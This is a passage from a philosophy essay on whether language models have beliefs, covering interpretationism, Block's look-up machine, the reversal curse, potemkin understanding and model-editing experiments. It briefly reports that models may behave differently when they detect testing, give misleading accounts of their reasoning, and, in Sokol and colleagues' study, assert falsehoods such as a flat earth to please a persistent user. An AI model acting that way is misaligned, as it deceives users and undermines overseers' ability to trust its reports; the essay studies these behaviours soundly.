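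The argument also depends on what "answer" means. A pocket calculator can answer "What is seven times eight?", but nobody infers that it has beliefs. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this sense, the observation is obviously true but the links do not follow. If answering requires understanding, the links are plausible, but critics will deny that ChatGPT answers questions. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are speaking literally and sincerely when they say that ChatGPT understands questions, but what they say could still be false.

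### Block's look-up machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers first write down every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the user types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one and prints its next line. Block said the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

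If the machine behaves exactly like a believer but has no beliefs, interpretationism is false. Interpretationism is a theory of what belief is, so it should give the right answer about the machine even if, as an interpretationist might object, no one could build it. Even if there were only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations of thirty turns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Interpretationists can avoid the problem by requiring that the behaviour not come from a stored list, but they then have to consider what happens inside the system. Lewis can do this more easily than Dennett, because his interpreter knows all the physical facts about Karl.

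Block's machine is a much weaker objection to Cappelen and Dever, who treat behaviour as evidence of beliefs and not as what beliefs consist in. If we see Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we have good reason to think that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. To undermine the evidence from behaviour, a critic would have to show that language models share whatever makes Block's machine mindless. Language models do not store a whole conversation for every occasion, since they are too small to store even most of their training text. So Block's machine gives us a reason to check how a model produces its answers, but little reason to think that the model has no beliefs.

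### Attributing too much

DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to far too many things. We could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying it wants to find dust, or say that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess. He thinks such descriptions can make sense of behaviour without being accurate, and that they encourage people to think machines have the same psychological states as living things.

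Interpretationists can plausibly deny that the vacuum cleaner wants dust. If it just moves forward until it hits something and then turns, that simple description predicts its movements better than a desire for dust does. Deep Blue is harder for them, since the intentional stance may well be the best way to predict its moves. Dennett would accept that it has beliefs of a limited kind. People who find this absurd have a reason to reject interpretationism, whatever they think about language models.

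DeVita proposes describing AI systems in more neutral terms, using what he calls cognitive graphs. In a K-state, which resembles knowledge, a system takes a query, finds the relevant part of its stored information and produces a correct answer. In a B-state, which resembles belief, it also estimates its certainty on a scale from 0 to 1. In a D-state, which resembles desire, it ranks the possible outputs and produces the top one. If someone asks what colour the sky is, a system in a K-state might answer "blue", while one in a B-state might give "blue" a certainty of 0.8. DeVita avoids psychological words in these descriptions, but he still assumes that some of the stored information is about the sky, so the descriptions can't explain what makes it about the sky.

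In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers avoids the dispute in a different way. He says that a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret it as believing it, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. An interpretationist would call these beliefs and desires. Chalmers leaves open whether they are, and uses the terms only to describe the behaviour. For instance, a programmer could explain a chatbot's mistake by saying that it quasi-believed a file was in the wrong folder, without first settling whether chatbots have beliefs.

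DeVita finds such explanations hollow because they use psychological words while ignoring any distinctive states inside the system. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel like one of degree. But this description did not fit ELIZA very well, because someone who wanted to know more about you would use your answers to choose better questions, and ELIZA mostly turned the user's words into new questions. Congdon is right, though, that we will eventually need to know whether a quasi-belief is a belief. For example, if a being's moral standing depends on whether it has desires, finding that it has quasi-desires does not settle whether it has moral standing.

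### Whose beliefs they would be

Several different things might have the beliefs we attribute to "the model". Chalmers considers the network, the hardware that runs it, a running copy of it in software, and the thread of a single conversation. He argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory.

This choice has clear advantages for an interpreter. One user may tell a chatbot that her meeting is on Monday while another tells it that his only meeting is on Friday. The network's weights don't change in either case, so it would be odd to say that the network had formed both beliefs. We can't easily attribute them to the hardware either, because one computer may handle many conversations and an operator may move a conversation to another computer. But in each conversation, the chatbot can later use what that user told it.

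Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of chatbots as playing roles. If a user asks a chatbot to play a sea captain who believes the earth is flat, it may defend that belief over many messages. An interpretationist could say that the captain believes it, since this explains the captain's remarks. But if the user ends the game and the chatbot then says that the earth is round, we can explain the whole conversation more simply by saying that the chatbot believed this all along and was pretending.

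Shanahan would add that the helpful assistant the chatbot returns to is also a character. If so, the chatbot may only have switched roles. We could check whether anything stays the same in both. Suppose the captain insists that the earth is flat but gives sailing distances that are correct only on a globe. This would be some evidence that both characters depend on the same information about the earth. If everything changed with the character, we would have less reason to attribute beliefs to anything beyond the character.

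### Whether instability rules out beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that chatbots have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a request can make a chatbot behave very differently. A person who wants something will usually try several ways of getting it, and won't stop wanting it because someone has reworded a question. If a chatbot's apparent goals depend on the wording, saying that it has those goals does little to explain its behavior.

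They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent. A chatbot playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while one writing a poem in another conversation has different desires. This fits well with Chalmers's view that we are talking to something tied to a conversation. It explains why beliefs and desires might differ between conversations, but not why they are unstable within one.

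We can test whether a chatbot has a settled belief by copying a conversation and continuing each copy differently, which we can't do with people. Suppose we ask ten copies whether a bridge is safe, using slightly different words each time, and six say yes and four say no. All ten continue the same conversation, so they can't disagree because they were separate agents before we asked. Interpretationists count what a system would do as well as what it does, so they should conclude that the chatbot had no settled belief about the bridge. It could still have many other beliefs. Chalmers similarly thinks that chatbots are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, even if they lack them on subjects where their answers conflict.

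Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that a stable desire, such as the desire to please the user, might explain the changing answers. The chatbot would then often say things it doesn't believe. This is possible, but if we can explain any inconsistency as a lie, we can attribute almost any beliefs to a chatbot. To be useful, the explanation has to predict which changes of wording will change the answer. A chatbot that wants to please the user should change its answer when the user reveals an opinion, but not when the user adds a comma.

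Goldstein and Levinstein discuss experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. The version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as the proposer if it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think such changes suggest that models can reason about other players. But the changes could also reflect instability, since earlier text changed what the model did later. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary irrelevant parts of the text and see whether the model's offers changed just as much.

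### Agents that work for days

Agents provide better evidence of goals than short conversations do. A coding agent can divide a task into parts, write a program, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein say it is natural for an interpretationist to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to give the user what they asked for, and a plan.

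In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that sixteen Claude agents working in parallel had written a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they wrote around 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each session began with no memory of the others, so the agents kept progress notes in shared files. They also used files to show one another which tasks they had taken. Carlini chose the goal and designed the tests. He reported that new features often broke parts of the compiler that had worked before.

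Attributing beliefs and desires to these agents is useful for predicting what they would do. If the notes wrongly listed part of the compiler as finished, we would expect an agent to work on something else until a failed test showed the mistake, as a person with that false belief would. The agents also had to keep adjusting to test results, so their success is harder to explain as the repetition of familiar text. But this is one project, described by the company that sells the model, and it shows much more about the agents' beliefs about code than about their other beliefs.

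Goldstein and Levinstein have several reservations about agents. One is that agents get their goals from users, so any desires we attribute to them depend on their instructions. This alone does not seem to be a serious objection, since employees also pursue goals that their employers set. But an employee usually has other desires that explain why she does what she is told, such as wanting to be paid, while an agent's only comparable desire may be to follow instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's argument that training gives models shallow habits, not an ability to weigh values against each other. Training, developers' instructions and users' requests can conflict, and an agent may have no clear order of priority among them.

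Another reservation is that an agent without lasting memory can't build a stable set of beliefs over many sessions. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights, however, usually stay fixed once it is in use. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from what it reads in a conversation, and that people often forget things too. On this view, a model could have beliefs during a conversation even if the information stored in its weights did not count as beliefs.

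The compiler agents' notes did last from one session to the next. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to remember where a museum is believes it is there even before he looks up the address. If they are right, beliefs about the compiler could have lasted in the agents' notes. But all sixteen agents used these notes, so the beliefs might belong to the whole group.

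### Studying behaviour before internals

Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to find out whether models have beliefs by looking inside them, because researchers can examine every part of a network but have less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers should first study behaviour across many situations, because otherwise they may not know what the states they find inside a network are for.

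Two examples from neuroscience illustrate how observing behavior can guide the study of mechanisms. Someone who studied a single ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover that animals fly, but someone who had watched birds flap their wings would know to ask how feathers help. Weakly electric fish produce electric fields that help them find objects in the dark. Researchers first studied the brains of these fish using electrical signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish catch prey, they learned that these signals mainly resembled communication from other fish, while prey produced much more local signals. When the researchers tried local signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

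Friedman and Duede apply this to the difference between believing something and accepting it. Someone accepts a claim when they act on it for some purpose, whether or not they believe it. For example, a lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent but not bet her own money on it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. An internal state that affected a model's answers could be a belief or an acceptance. Researchers could tell which only by changing the evidence and the stakes separately and seeing what the model did.

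To test whether a language model believes a claim, researchers could vary four things: its training or standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. For example, a chatbot might discuss a medicine in casual conversation, in an advertisement and in advice to a patient. If it called the medicine safe only in the advertisement, it would probably be accepting the claim for the purpose of the task. If it did so in all three and changed its answer when shown a good clinical trial that found otherwise, we would have more reason to say that it believed the claim.

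Friedman and Duede think that behavioural research can answer many practical questions without settling whether models have mental states, though they do not reject research on the inside of networks. Their advice about the order of research is sensible, but behaviour cannot answer every question. No conversation within the one-hour limit could reveal that Block's machine was looking up its replies. Friedman and Duede also point out that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, and that its account of how it reached an answer is often misleading. In both cases, researchers may need to look inside the model to check what its behaviour seems to show.

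### Whether a model could have a separate world

Interpreters usually assume that a chatbot's beliefs, if it has any, are about the same world as ours. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi holds instead that language models construct a separate world of their own. The media theorist Shane Denson argues against her using Davidson's essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974).

In that essay, Davidson argues against the idea that different people might organise experience using sets of concepts so different that neither could be translated into the other. If we could translate nothing a group of people said, he argues, we would have no good reason to think they were speaking a language. If we could translate some of it, we would do so by assuming they agreed with us about a great deal, so we could identify particular disagreements but not a wholly different set of concepts. Davidson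 did not conclude that everyone shares one set of concepts, because he thought if we can't make sense of there being different sets, we can't make sense of there being just one either.

Davidson's argument raises a difficulty for the view that language models have a world of their own. When a chatbot says that Paris is in Germany, we say that it is wrong about Paris, so we take its sentence to be about our world. If it also had concepts that no one could ever connect with ours, Davidson would ask what reason we had to call them concepts. But his argument does not show that chatbots have concepts of our world. Their sentences could be easy to translate because they came from people's sentences, even if the chatbots had no concepts at all.

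The argument also relies on Davidson's claim that anything we could not interpret is not thought. Ellis's objections to that claim apply here too, since there might be thoughts that no interpreter could discover. Cappelen and Dever suggest that AI systems might have some beliefs with contents that people do not, and perhaps cannot, have. Davidson's argument is compatible with less extreme differences. For instance, a model might group certain plants, fabrics and musical chords for which no human language has a common word. Researchers could discover this by comparing how the model uses words they already understand, and could then introduce a word for the group.

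## Tests of whether a model's answers hang together

A chatbot that prints "Oaks are trees" may also accept that oaks have roots, that a garden with an oak has a tree, and that someone who has felled an oak has felled a tree. The more of these consequences it draws, the more its first sentence seems to express a belief connected to others. If it draws none of them, or accepts them and then denies them, a holist has little reason to credit it with the concept OAK. It would be much like Mrs T, who could say only that McKinley had been assassinated.

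Atomists have a weaker reason to be interested in these tests. On their view, a state could be about oaks no matter how muddled the system's answers were, but it would not be a concept if the system could not reason with it.

Contradictions count against a system only if it ought to be consistent. A library, for example, is no worse for holding books that contradict one another.

### Which models ought to be consistent

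In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone is irrational if she believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, because she fails to meet a requirement that applies to her. No such requirement applies to a toaster, so it is arational.

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a language model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. Someone who imagines she is the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one, but someone who believes it does. The standard of correctness for a belief is therefore truth. The standard for a state in a base model, however, is whether it helps to predict text. Even a false picture of the world would meet that standard if it was simpler than the truth and led to good predictions. Hofweber and colleagues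 conclude that base models generally have no beliefs and are not required to be consistent. Base models learn from texts that contradict one another, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

Rewarding truthful answers in later training can change this. As Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, it may give a model's states the function of tracking facts, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could happen if developers connected the model to a camera or chose its training texts for accuracy.

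People are also more or less sure of things, and Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure this in a model. The experimenter asks "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, which gives *as*(*p*), and of all those that amount to no, which gives *ds*(*p*). Evasive replies are left out. The model's degree of belief is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

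Suppose we ask whether oaks can live for a thousand years, and the model gives a probability of 0.56 to yes, 0.24 to no and 0.2 to evasions. Setting aside the evasions, its degree of belief is 0.56/0.8, or 0.7. If we then ask whether oaks *cannot* live that long and get 0.5, the answers are inconsistent, because the two figures should add up to 1.

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce showed why this matters to anyone who aims at the truth. We can score degrees of belief by taking the distance of each from 1 if the claim is true or from 0 if it is false, squaring those distances and adding them up. A lower score is better.

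| Degrees of belief in *p* and not-*p* | Score if *p* is true | Score if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The second row is better whatever the truth about oaks. Joyce proved that any set of degrees of belief that breaks the laws of probability is less accurate, in every case, than some set that obeys them. A model whose states have the function of being true therefore has a reason to obey these laws, just as people do.

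A chatbot's developers may have trained it to be truthful, but they first trained it on texts that conflict, so its contradictions might be failures of reason or faithful copies of those texts. To tell which, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues did this in a companion study and report that the model's probabilities tracked that amount. They think this largely supports the view that norms of rationality have some effect on models, but a system that only predicted text should show the same pattern.

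Davidson treats coherence as a condition for having beliefs at all, as well as something believers ought to aim for. On his view, a moderately inconsistent chatbot could be an irrational believer, but a wildly inconsistent one could not have beliefs.

### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher usually assumes a student who correctly defines "haiku" could also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this assumption holds for language models.

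Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so an examiner can rule out all the misunderstandings with a few questions. For example, a student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question is enough to reveal the mistake. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that sorts every possible definition and example into valid and invalid, and exactly one interpretation is correct. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that a person could answer entirely correctly only with the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after villages that were only façades, if it answers the keystone correctly but has a wrong interpretation, which by definition is one that no human has.

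In their leading example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then supplies words that don't rhyme when asked to write in that scheme, but recognises that they don't rhyme when asked about the result. Someone who had confused ABAB with AABB would have explained it wrongly, and someone who couldn't hear rhymes would not have noticed the failure, so neither misunderstanding accounts for all three answers.

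The main experiment covered seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they often went wrong in using the concept:

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
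| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Write a game with a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing part | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two figures differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification, so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts the doubled figures back into plain error rates. An error rate of 28 per cent is still poor for a system that has just given the right definition, but it is much better than a reader might assume from 0.55.

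Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a comparable group of people, so they did not test whether humans would make the same mistakes. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not, which is convincing for rhyme but less so elsewhere. They used the majority verdict of three psychologists to decide whether a Reddit post showed a given bias, and someone could define the bias perfectly and still disagree with that verdict. Some of the generation tasks also had extra conditions, such as that all the numbers in a game's payoff table be different, and a model could break such a condition and still understand the concept.

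A second, automated experiment shows the difficulty. Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote its own question, in which someone says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", and answered that the two speakers were third cousins. This is right, because their great-grandfathers were brothers, so their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents. But when the experimenters asked Claude to mark the answer, it did not accept it. Many people who know what a second cousin is would also miscount the generations here.

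Mancoridis and colleagues also had nine models produce an example or a non-example of each concept and then classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o's classification contradicted what it had produced 32 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the rate was only about 2 per cent. Yet even when DeepSeek-R1 had defined a concept correctly, it got about a quarter of its classifications and half of its edits wrong. A holist should treat inconsistency and consistent error differently, because an interpreter can't attribute a definite concept to a system that contradicts itself, while a system that is consistently wrong may have a definite concept that differs from ours. The low rates could also be misleading, because a model can easily be consistent if it produces only obvious examples.

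A test from medicine measures more directly whether models draw consequences from what they state. Some mutations make a tumour resistant to a drug, so a model that says a patient's tumour is resistant should not endorse the drug. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) reports that GPT-5 stated the resistance in 74.5 per cent of 302 cases, and contradicted itself by endorsing the drug in only 8.0 per cent of those. It endorsed the drug in 31.0 per cent of the cases where it said it did not know whether the tumour was resistant, and in 85.7 per cent of the 35 where it said there was no resistance. This is roughly what we would expect if its advice depended on what it took to be true. Claude Opus 5 showed the same tendency, but the older GPT-4o endorsed the drug more often when it had stated the resistance than when it said it did not know.

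### Learning a fact in one direction

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can normally say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't. They invented 30 celebrities for each of two word orders, name first and description first, wrote 30 versions of each fact and trained GPT-3 further on these sentences. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When they put the name first, it supplied the description from the name 50 per cent of the time and never supplied the name from the description.

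In the experiment with names first, Berglund and colleagues found no detectable difference between the probability the model gave to the right name and the probability it gave to a random one. As far as they could tell, learning the fact in one direction had not helped the model at all in the other, so the failure was not just a difficulty in finding the right word.

They also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79 per cent of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

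Not every statement can be reversed. Oaks are trees, but it doesn't follow that trees are oaks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test using pairs of relations such as "parent of" and "child of", and warns that a model that simply swapped the two names would sometimes be wrong. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit only one person.

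People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet. Berglund and colleagues did not test people on their facts, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one they found. GPT-4 could reverse a sentence that was in front of it, so it could make the inference but could not apply it to facts stored in its weights. This fits the idea that a model's beliefs might last only as long as a conversation, since a stored fact that the model can use in only one direction is closer to an association than to a belief.

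Later work has shown that the failure depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on one reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the problem to the design of these networks and argues that training them on both orders equally often would not solve it. But Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success rate from almost zero to 50 per cent by changing only its training data, so the design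 evidently does not make reversal impossible.

It is less clear how the largest current models would do. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses GPT-4's answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer to illustrate the problem. Asking a new chatbot the same question would prove little, because the example is famous and the model may have read about it. A fair test would require inventing new facts and being able to train the model on them.

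### "Not", rewording and translation

Early models had trouble with an even simpler kind of consistency. Anyone who thinks that a robin is a bird should not also accept that it isn't one. In 2020 the linguist Allyson Ettinger tested BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on pairs such as "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …". BERT had learned to associate robins with birds, but it preferred "bird" to "tree" in both sentences.

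Ettinger took her sentences from a 1983 experiment in which Ira Fischler and colleagues measured the electrical activity of people's brains as they read. An early response, which is usually larger when a word is unexpected, was larger for "tree" than for "bird" even after "A robin is not a". Yet the same people could say which sentences were true. BERT's preference therefore resembles people's first reaction to such a sentence, which followed the association between the words rather than the sentence's meaning. Current chatbots have no difficulty saying that a robin is not a tree.

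A believer should also give the same answer when someone rewords or translates a question. Jared Moore and colleagues found in 2024 that models were reasonably consistent across rewording, translation and changes of format on simple topics, but less so on controversial ones, according to *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026). Inconsistency on controversial questions is weak evidence that a model lacks the concepts involved, because a person who is undecided about euthanasia may answer differently from one day to the next and still know what euthanasia is.

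### Beliefs under pressure

Sokol and colleagues looked for beliefs that models would not give up. They distinguish how certain a belief is from how central it is, meaning how much else would have to change if it were false. Someone may be quite certain that her mother is at the café and readily drop the belief on hearing otherwise, but to give up 2 + 2 = 4 she would have to give up counting and measuring too. This is Quine's idea of a web of belief. Based on it, they expect a believer to protect a central belief even when she can't answer an argument against it.

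The test used five false statements: the earth is flat, the moon landing was faked, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. A researcher put one of these to a model. After the model rejected it, the researcher tried up to twenty ways of changing its answer. Some were appeals to friendship and trust. Others were sceptical arguments, for instance that the model had learned only from data it could not check. The rest used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised its way of arguing. None provided evidence about the earth, Spain or arithmetic. The model counted as giving way if it asserted the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

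All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough. When a researcher asked DeepSeek's reasoning model to take a risk "just between us", it replied that the earth was flat. Some of the eight models tested in February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and rejected the researcher's premises, but eventually gave way to the philosophical arguments. After conceding that they could not prove their own reasoning sound, they accepted that they had no right to reject the false statement. No model that gave way took the obvious alternative of admitting that it couldn't answer the sceptic while still holding that 2 + 2 = 4.

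The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. A model counted as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of five conversations, and the published results do not separate assertion from suspended judgement. Sokol and colleagues also say in one place that each conversation stopped when the model gave way and in another that it ran for all twenty turns. They did not test people, and a person might say that the earth was flat just to end an hour-long conversation with an insistent stranger.

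A model might likewise be going along with the researcher. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model marked as hypothetical, but accept that they could not exclude unmarked pretence. To check, we could ask a model that has just agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 to add up a restaurant bill. If it adds correctly, it has changed only what it says about arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues suggest looking inside the network to see whether its representation of the claim changes when the model gives in.

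A model can give up a belief without losing the concepts involved in it. After agreeing that the earth was flat, GPT-4o said that the horizon would be the edge of a plain and that ships would shrink into the distance without dipping below it. These are the right consequences to draw from a false premise, and a system that had only learned to put "earth" next to "round" could not easily have drawn them. The conversation is evidence that GPT-4o had no firm belief about the earth's shape, but also some evidence that it could reason about it.

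### What a score can show

Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, which is what she knows, from her performance, which also depends on things like memory and attention. A person who can multiply may get 47 × 86 wrong in her head but right on paper. Something similar may explain why the models couldn't reverse a fact from memory but could reverse it when it was in the prompt. This explanation needs evidence, though, because otherwise it could be used to excuse any failure. The survey of reasoning failures describes a problem in which a model is given the names of three grandfathers, their sons and their grandsons, and has to identify the grandson of one of them. The model divided its probability almost equally among the three grandsons (0.33, 0.32 and 0.31). All the facts were in the prompt, so the model can't have failed because it couldn't recall them. The information about the other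 two families may have interfered, which we could test by removing it.

People are inconsistent too. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been concerned about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and a feminist. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 85 per cent of the people in one version of the experiment chose it. Nobody concludes that they lacked the concept BANK TELLER, and the same mistake would be no better evidence that a model lacks it.

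A high score is also hard to interpret because it may come from a statistical trick or rote repetition, as MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* points out. Definitions are especially easy to repeat. A correct definition of "haiku", for example, appears on many web pages. Mancoridis and colleagues guarded against repetition in part by taking some of their examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. For the same reason, surprising consequences make better tests than familiar ones. Many textbooks say that oaks are plants, but probably nobody has written down whether an oak would fit in a violin case.

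Holists can't say what score would be enough, because Davidson refused to list the beliefs that a thinker needs. Examiners therefore have to choose how strict to be, and any pass mark also depends heavily on the form of the test. If mistakes are independent of one another, a system that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly has about a 74 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right, while one that answers 90 per cent correctly has only about a 35 per cent chance.

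We learn more from the pattern of a system's mistakes than from their number. Suppose two systems each answer 80 out of 100 questions about oaks correctly. The first gets all 20 questions about evergreen oaks wrong, in the same way however we word them. We can explain this by saying that it believes all oaks lose their leaves in autumn, a mistake many people make. The second gets 20 unrelated questions wrong, and a different 20 when we reword the questions. No single false belief about oaks would explain its answers, and if we attributed a separate one to it for each mistake, we would have to replace them all the next time we asked.

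## Experiments that change one belief and watch the rest

A chatbot that says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will also say that it is in France, but it may have learned the two answers from different web pages, in which case neither depends on the other. An experimenter can check by changing only the answer about the city, for example to Rome. If the model then says, with no further training, that the tower is in Italy, its answer about the country probably depended on its answer about the city.

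Of the behavioural tests, this one bears most directly on belief holism. If holists are right, changing one belief should change others in a sensible way. If nothing else changed, the model would be like Mrs T in reverse, having gained a sentence without any of the connected beliefs. But sensible changes would not refute atomism, since atomists also expect beliefs to affect one another.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

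Suppose a model now holds that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It should then place the tower in Italy, closer to the Colosseum than to Notre-Dame, and tell anyone who wants to climb it to buy a ticket to Rome. It should still give the tower's height as about 330 metres and place the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower really stands, in Paris. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) includes a check on the location of the Champ de Mars.

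Other questions have no clear answer. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 world's fair in Paris. If a model puts it in Rome, the model's other answers could imply that someone moved it or that it has always stood there.

| Question | If someone moved it last year | If it has always stood in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy |
| How tall is it? | About 330 metres | About 330 metres |
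| Where was it in 1950? | Paris | Rome |
| Did visitors to the 1889 fair climb it? | Yes | No |
| Did Eiffel's company build it? | Yes | Perhaps |

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). In their example, someone who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. David Lewis's work suggests choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it is often unclear which that is. If the tower were in Italy, most of history would be unchanged, but thousands of tonnes of iron would have had to be transported there.

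A person who heard that the tower was in Rome would also want to know who said so. A newspaper report of the move would support the first column, while a line in a comic film would support neither column. Experimenters usually give the model only the sentence, without a source. Even with the same evidence, two people can rationally reach different conclusions if they started with different beliefs. We therefore need to know what else a model believed to judge whether it revised its beliefs rationally. The most radical changes are the hardest to judge. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and told everyone it was rock. The fairest tests check consequences that hold on every reasonable interpretation, such as that the tower is in Italy.

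### Changing the weights directly

One way to change what a model says is to alter a few of its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME, which treats the small network inside a layer as a kind of memory. The vector for a subject goes in, and a vector carrying information about that subject comes out. If *W* stands for the network's original weights and *k* for the vector that goes in, then after the edit

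new output = Wk + (v · k)u.

Here *u* is a correction that makes "Rome" more likely, and *v* · *k* measures how well the input matches a pattern chosen for the Eiffel Tower. If the match is 1 for the tower and 0.02 for Notre-Dame, the tower gets the whole correction and Notre-Dame gets a fiftieth of it.

This makes the edit precise but narrow. A request for famous landmarks in Rome doesn't mention the tower, so the edit may not change the answer. Meng and colleagues say their edits work in only one direction, much as Berglund and colleagues found for facts that models learn in training.

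Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how far such edits spread. They built a set of edits from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false statements about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. They then used six kinds of question to check each edit. For example, these are the checks for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

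| What the test checks | What the model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is Nicholas's brother |
| Facts about the new brother | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's |
| Facts that lead to Prince | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Other names for Prince | Nicholas is a brother of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
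| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother is the same as before |

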